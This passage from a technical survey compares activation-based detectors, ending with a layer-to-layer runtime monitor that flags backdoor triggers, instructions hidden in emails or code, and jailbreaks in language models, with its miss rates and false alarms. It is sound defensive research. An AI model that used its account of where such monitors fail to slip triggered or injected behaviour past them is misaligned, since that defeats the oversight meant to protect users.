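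The measurements are still valid despite this error in the theory, because the sign of a gate and its distance from zero are well defined whatever function comes next, and a classifier can learn from them. However, the experiments don't support the theory. Each of the seven statistics identified a text's source well on its own, and the first few layers were enough. The distance to the closest boundary in the whole text was slightly less informative than the other statistics. A count of positive gates in early layers may mostly reflect vocabulary and format, which differ greatly between patents, code and comments.

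The method is also a classifier for one known kind of text, not an anomaly detector. It needs toxic examples to learn from, and the experiments don't show that it would flag a problem absent from its training labels.

### When a few values control the distances

Massive activations further complicate distances to boundaries in transformers. These are a handful of entries in the hidden vectors that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. They usually occur in the same dimensions whatever the text, and often at the first token, full stops or line breaks.

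*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proves that a massive activation can push an input away from every boundary of a ReLU layer. For a neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) and no bias, the input (1, 0.5) lies at distance 1.0 from the boundary. Raising its first entry to 100 increases the distance to 60.4. The theorem requires one entry to dominate the vector and every neuron to give that entry enough weight.

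The idea was tested by setting the largest activations to zero and counting how many neuron boundaries cut through a small neighborhood of the input. This count is called local complexity. As a control, the same number of randomly chosen activations were set to zero.

| Model | Unchanged | Largest removed | Random ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 47.6 | 62.0 | 47.2 |
| Small GPT (text) | 11.7 | 43.1 | 11.6 |
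| Pythia 160M (text) | 2,483 | 3,256 | 2,518 |

Removing four to six values brought many more boundaries close to the input, while removing random values had little effect. But removing the four to six values also damaged the models. The small GPT's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.0%, so this damage may explain part of the change in geometry.

Among the toxicity features, the average distance and its spread over tokens may therefore partly measure how many line breaks and full stops a text has. Normalization limits this effect in Llama, because the gates receive vectors of roughly fixed length. But a massive activation can still dominate a vector's direction, which would give a full stop nearly the same gate pattern in any text.

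The distances also depend on when training stops. Fahradyan and colleagues describe local complexity around data points as falling, then rising, then falling again as massive activations grow. Humayun and colleagues' finding that regions become denser around images may therefore hold for only part of training. A threshold chosen for one version of a model might not work for the next.

### Boxes on image transformers

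A detector can leave out gate patterns if they are hard to interpret. Yahiaoui and colleagues left them out when they applied their box score to two image transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. They kept the same settings as before, but replaced activation fractions and the other channel statistics with the output of the last block, which they used both to form the groups and to draw the boxes.

The table gives AUROCs for models trained on ImageNet-1K. The box score is the exceedance count averaged over classes.

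| Detector | Near, ViT | Near, Swin | Far, ViT | Far, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box score | 82.3% | 83.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.1% | 78.3% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| ViM | 77.0% | 75.2% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Softmax confidence | 73.5% | 76.8% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| ASH | 53.2% | 46.5% | 51.6% | 44.6% |

ViM combines the class scores with a measure of how far an image's features lie outside their usual subspace. It detected far anomalies best, but only slightly better than the box score. For near anomalies, the box score beat every other method tested. Even without averaging over classes, the box score reached 82.0% and 81.3%, so most of its performance came from the boxes, unlike on the convolutional network.

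The box score had its clearest lead on near anomalies in a setting where it used no linear regions, so gate patterns are clearly not necessary for that lead, though they might still be useful. The comparison lacks SCALE, the strongest method on the convolutional ImageNet classifier, because no results for it on these transformers were available. SCALE builds on ASH, which changes hidden values before computing a score. On far anomalies, ASH fell from 95.7% with the convolutional network to about chance here, so a detector's results on one architecture are a poor guide to its results on another.

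### Changes from layer to layer

For language models, the closest alternative to the toxicity features is a runtime monitor that needs no labelled attacks. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) measure how much each block changes a hidden vector. They expect small, regular changes for ordinary prompts, and an unusual jump in some layer when a prompt triggers a backdoor or overrides the model's instructions.

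The monitor reads the vector of the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything:

1. Subtract each layer's vector from the next layer's vector.
2. Compare every entry of the difference with its mean and standard deviation on 200 ordinary prompts, then combine the deviations into one score for the layer.
3. Put the scores of all layers on a common scale, and compute how unusual they are together, allowing for layers that normally rise and fall in step.
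4. Block the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold that about 90% of the ordinary prompts stay below.

The third step can detect an unusual combination of scores even when each layer's score looks normal on its own. Suppose the scores of two layers have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 standard deviations above average, the combined distance is 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, the distance is 8.9, because scores this correlated almost never fall so far on opposite sides of their averages.

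Min and colleagues tested four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 56 combinations of model, backdoor and task:

| Model | Triggered prompts that got through | Ordinary prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 12.5% |

The last two rows each leave out one backdoored model in which about 77% of triggered prompts got through. Min and colleagues exclude these models because they also misbehaved on ordinary prompts, so there was little difference to detect. Including them raises the averages to 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% for Llama-3. Someone who downloads a model can't know beforehand whether it is one of these.

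False alarms are a bigger practical problem. If one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, the monitor would block roughly 125 to 157 ordinary prompts for each triggered prompt it caught. The monitor adds less than 0.1% to the running time, so it could serve as a first check before a slower and more accurate one.

The same method also worked on attacks that need no backdoor. It flagged every prompt with a written instruction hidden in an email or a programming question. When code was hidden in a programming question, where code is normal, the method caught 43% of the prompts on Llama-3 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. Across three types of jailbreak, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, it caught between 62% and 100%.

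The monitor may be reacting partly to subject matter. On Qwen2.5-14B, it also flagged 92% of harmful requests that contained no trick, compared with 27% on Llama-3. The monitor had learned what is normal from ordinary instructions, so a request on an unusual subject may look anomalous even if the model handles it normally and refuses.

The toxicity features and the layer-to-layer monitor make opposite compromises. Training on labels lets the toxicity classifier ignore harmless differences and focus on its target, which helps explain its high AUROC, but ties it to the kind of text it was trained on. The monitor covers several threats with one threshold, but raises false alarms as a result. Min and colleagues' comparison on jailbreaks suggests a similar tradeoff. A detector trained on labelled examples of each attack reached AUROCs of 99% to 100% in three of four settings, but needed 65 to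 113 times as much computation per prompt as the monitor.

None of the published comparisons covered here tests gate statistics and layer-to-layer changes on the same prompts. The changes include more of the computation, since each is the sum of the attention and MLP contributions, whereas gate statistics describe only how a vector enters the MLP. A direct test would calibrate both on the same 200 ordinary prompts, without labels, and measure how many attacks each detects at the same false-alarm rate.
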